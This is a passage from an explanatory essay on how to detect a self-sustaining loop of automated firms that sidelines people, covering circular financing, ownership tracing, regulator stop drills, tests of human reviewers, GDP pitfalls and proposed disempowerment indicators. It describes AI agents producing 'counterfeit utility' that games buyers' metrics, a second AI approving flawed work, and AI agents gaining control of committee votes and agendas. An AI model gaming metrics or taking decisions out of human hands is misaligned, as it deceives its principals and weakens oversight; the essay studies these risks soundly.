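In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals *circular financing* because some of the suppliers' money comes back to them as sales. Here the investment could cover at most half of the purchase, so the rest had to come from customers or other investors.

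Circular financing can inflate sales figures. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all at a cloud company. The cloud company then spends $8 billion of it on chips from the chip maker and the other $2 billion on wages, electricity and buildings. The companies report $18 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the chip maker had no costs and reinvested its $8 billion in the laboratory, the second round would be a fifth smaller than the first, and after ten such rounds about a tenth of the money would be left.

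Circular financing needs fresh money from outside savers to keep going, so it is almost the opposite of a self-sustaining loop. It isn't necessarily suspicious, since suppliers have often lent to their customers, but the results have sometimes been bad. The telecoms equipment maker Lucent lent to its customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of them failed.

A key figure is the share of money that leaves the group in each round. If it falls because the group generates its own power, makes its own chips and does its own repairs, and output keeps growing, the group is starting to look like Alexander's steel and robot companies. The share can also fall because the companies hide costs or delay bills, but then they will run short of cash.

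A second measure would be the share of AI investment that AI profits could cover without household savings or outside loans, which is close to the breakaway condition in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. Companies publish some of the necessary figures in their accounts, but no official series compiles them for AI. A high share would still have an ordinary explanation, since profitable companies have always financed their own expansion. To show a closed loop, investment would have to continue after both outside finance and human customers had fallen away.

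### Owners: tracing shares to people

In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of Americans held 50.2% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, the next 9% held 37.2%, and the poorer half held 1.1%, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). The figures measure how unequal ownership is among households, but not how much of the stock market belongs to people. They cover only what households already hold, so a company without owners wouldn't appear in them.

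For that, someone would have to trace each company's shares through funds and other companies. If people directly own a fraction $d_i$ of company $i$, and company $j$ owns a fraction $c_{ij}$ of it, the share that belongs to people in the end is

$$t_i = d_i + \sum_j c_{ij}\,t_j$$

For the earlier pair of companies that each own 90% of the other, $t$ is 1. If an ownerless LLC buys half of the people's 10% stake in each company, then $t = 0.05 + 0.9t$, which gives $t = 0.5$. Half of all the profits no longer reach people, even though the LLC owns only 5% of each company, because the companies own so much of each other.

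Official figures don't trace shares to the people who ultimately own them. An untraceable stake may well have an innocent explanation, such as a charity or a foreign fund that reports its investors elsewhere. Repeated refusals to pay dividends would be stronger evidence of a closed loop. If shareholders voted for a dividend that a profitable firm could afford, and the firm's software kept reinvesting the money, the owners would have lost control regardless of what the share register showed. Low dividends alone prove little, since young companies often pay none.

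Share ownership already affects how much people buy. Econbrowser cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that higher share prices accounted for about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025, with each extra dollar of share wealth adding 2.7 cents of spending. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* puts the figure at only 1.6 cents for a dollar of wealth from AI profits, because it assumes that the richest tenth, who own most shares, spend 0.8 cents of each dollar they gain while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. If the two groups owned equal amounts, the same assumptions would give about 4.2 cents. So people could own every automated firm and still become less important as customers if there were few owners.

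### Rule-makers: can anyone stop the trade?

Regulators could test this link in a small automated market by tracing a hundred payments to the responsible people, confirming what each payment bought, and then stopping the trade for an hour. They would record how many payments they could trace and how long it took to stop the trade.

Nobody seems to run regular drills of this kind, so the only evidence comes from accidents and research. The evidence from one futures exchange is encouraging, because the exchange's own computers paused E-mini trading in 2010. Researchers studying x402 could trace the payments but could not confirm what the money had bought. Nobody has had occasion to test a group of automated firms with their own mines and power plants.

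A failed drill might only mean that the agency was understaffed or the law was outdated, which a government can fix. It would be more worrying if officials had the staff and the legal power, found the right firms, and still couldn't act because people relied on those firms for food or electricity, as happens to governments in the production web.

Human approval also needs testing, since a reviewer may approve whatever an AI recommends. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples that they ought to flag. If someone approves all twenty planted bad payments, their approval provides very little oversight. A commenter on the post adds that such tests mostly find the failures people expect. The tests can miss a reviewer who spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an organisation that takes months to respond.

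### Why rising output proves little

Production figures would probably look excellent while a loop was forming. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A narrower measure, consumer spending plus private fixed investment, grew by 5.8%. Both rose partly because people bought more, but the narrower measure can rise even when people buy less. If consumers spend 80 and firms invest 20, a 5% fall in consumer spending and a 50% rise in investment would raise the total from 100 to 106.

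Output can also mislead in what Catalini and colleagues call a *hollow economy*, where measured output soars while people get less and less of what they wanted. The agents produce *counterfeit utility*, work that scores well on the buyer's metrics but doesn't serve the buyer's purpose. For example, an insurer might pay for every claim that an agent closes within a minute. The agents close a million claims, and a second AI with the same blind spots approves them. The sales figures include all million at full price, even though the insurer's customers find out months later that many of the decisions were wrong.

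In their model, adding one more agent is worth

$$v\,s-(1-\tau)(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the share of agents' work that people can verify, $v$ is the value of the verified work, and $\tau$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely agents' goals match what people want. If $v$ is 1 and people can verify 40% of the work, an extra agent does more good than harm as long as $\tau$ is above about 0.33. If they can verify only 20%, $\tau$ has to be above 0.75. Below that level, every new agent uses up more than it contributes, even though measured activity still rises.

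Catalini and colleagues expect the waste in a hollow economy to grow until it crowds out both consumption and investment. Such an economy would eventually use up the resources it depends on, so it is not a self-sustaining loop. Alexander's companies, by contrast, really do make steel. GDP could rise for years in either case, so an observer would need to inspect the goods and ask who wanted them to tell which was happening.

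Transaction counts are an even worse measure. An operator can create millions of payments at almost no cost, which is why Ling and colleagues check whether money leaves the payer's own group. Two firms that trade only with each other can also eliminate all their transactions by merging. Catalini and colleagues advise investors to count only verified activity, so a platform that can verify 5% of its ten million transactions would count as having half a million.

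### Early signs and late ones

The statistics that governments publish tend to be the ones that would move late.

| Link | Measure | Latest US reading | When it would probably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Pay and benefits as a share of income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Late |
| Worker | Days a supply chain can run without people | No official figure | Early |
| Customer | Household consumption as a share of GDP | 67.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Late |
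| Customer | Rounds of trade before half of output reaches people | No official figure | Early |
| Saver | Share of AI investment that AI profits could cover | No official figure | Early |
| Owner | Share of company equity traceable to people | No official figure | Early |
| Rule-maker | Time needed to trace and stop automated trade | No regular test | Late, unless regulators hold drills |

Pay and consumption are late signs because they average over the whole economy. A loop that made up 1% of output and doubled every two years would be only about 8% of today's output after six years, and normal economic fluctuations could hide it. After another six years it would be 64%. By then its firms might own the mines and power plants that a government would need to control.

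Chen lists eleven predictions, roughly in the order they should appear, and gives the result that would count against each. Weak pay or rising unemployment among white-collar workers should be among the earliest signs, along with falling sales of software that companies license per employee. A drop in how often money changes hands should come late. The first sign is likely to be jobs that companies never create, but it is the hardest to see because companies keep no record of the people they would have hired.

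Chen states in advance what would prove a prediction wrong, which is good practice and something few other writers on the subject do. The prediction about payments, for instance, fails if stablecoins stay below 5% of card volume through 2028. But the list is meant to detect a slump in demand, including trouble in mortgages and private lending. Few of its signs might appear if a loop formed alongside a comfortable human economy, and a severe slump could produce most of them without any loop.

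### Indicators that others have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Spending is the most useful of the three for detecting a loop, since firms that supplied one another would have to pay for inputs, but detecting a loop would also require knowing where the money went. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather such indicators for the public, covering culture and government as well as the economy.

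Other sets of indicators mostly measure how much AI there is. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy demand and changes in the labour market. An advantage of these measures is that public data exist. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that adoption figures can't separate uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may be getting exactly what they want. Around the end of 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, but these figures don't measure who was in charge.

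*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* calculates a score for the US economy. For each dollar of AI profit, it adds 1.6 cents of spending by shareholders and 0.5 cents of wider pay gains, then subtracts 2.5 cents of pay lost by exposed workers. The result is about −0.4 cents, which is slightly harmful. But the two pay figures are assumptions. If exposed workers lost 2 cents instead of 2.5, the score would be positive.

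The most direct attempt to measure people's influence comes from the research organisation RAND. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted measure exists. They propose looking at how many groups can settle a decision, how small such a group can be, and who belongs to it.

Suppose a company's investment committee has five members, any three of whom can approve a plan. If AI agents hold two of the seats, every plan still needs at least one human vote, and the three people can approve plans by themselves. If AI agents get a third seat, the human share of seats drops only from 60% to 40%, but the AI agents can now approve plans without any human vote, and the two people can no longer approve one without an AI agent's vote.

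This would be easy to apply to boards and committees, whose voting rules are written down, but harder to apply to a market, where nobody votes and a thousand firms may each make a small part of the decision. Votes also matter less if an AI chooses which plans the committee sees, a danger that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. They also recommend that organisations test whether decisions could be handed back to people, which depends on keeping staff who still know how to make them. A steel company could try this by letting people choose its suppliers for a week.
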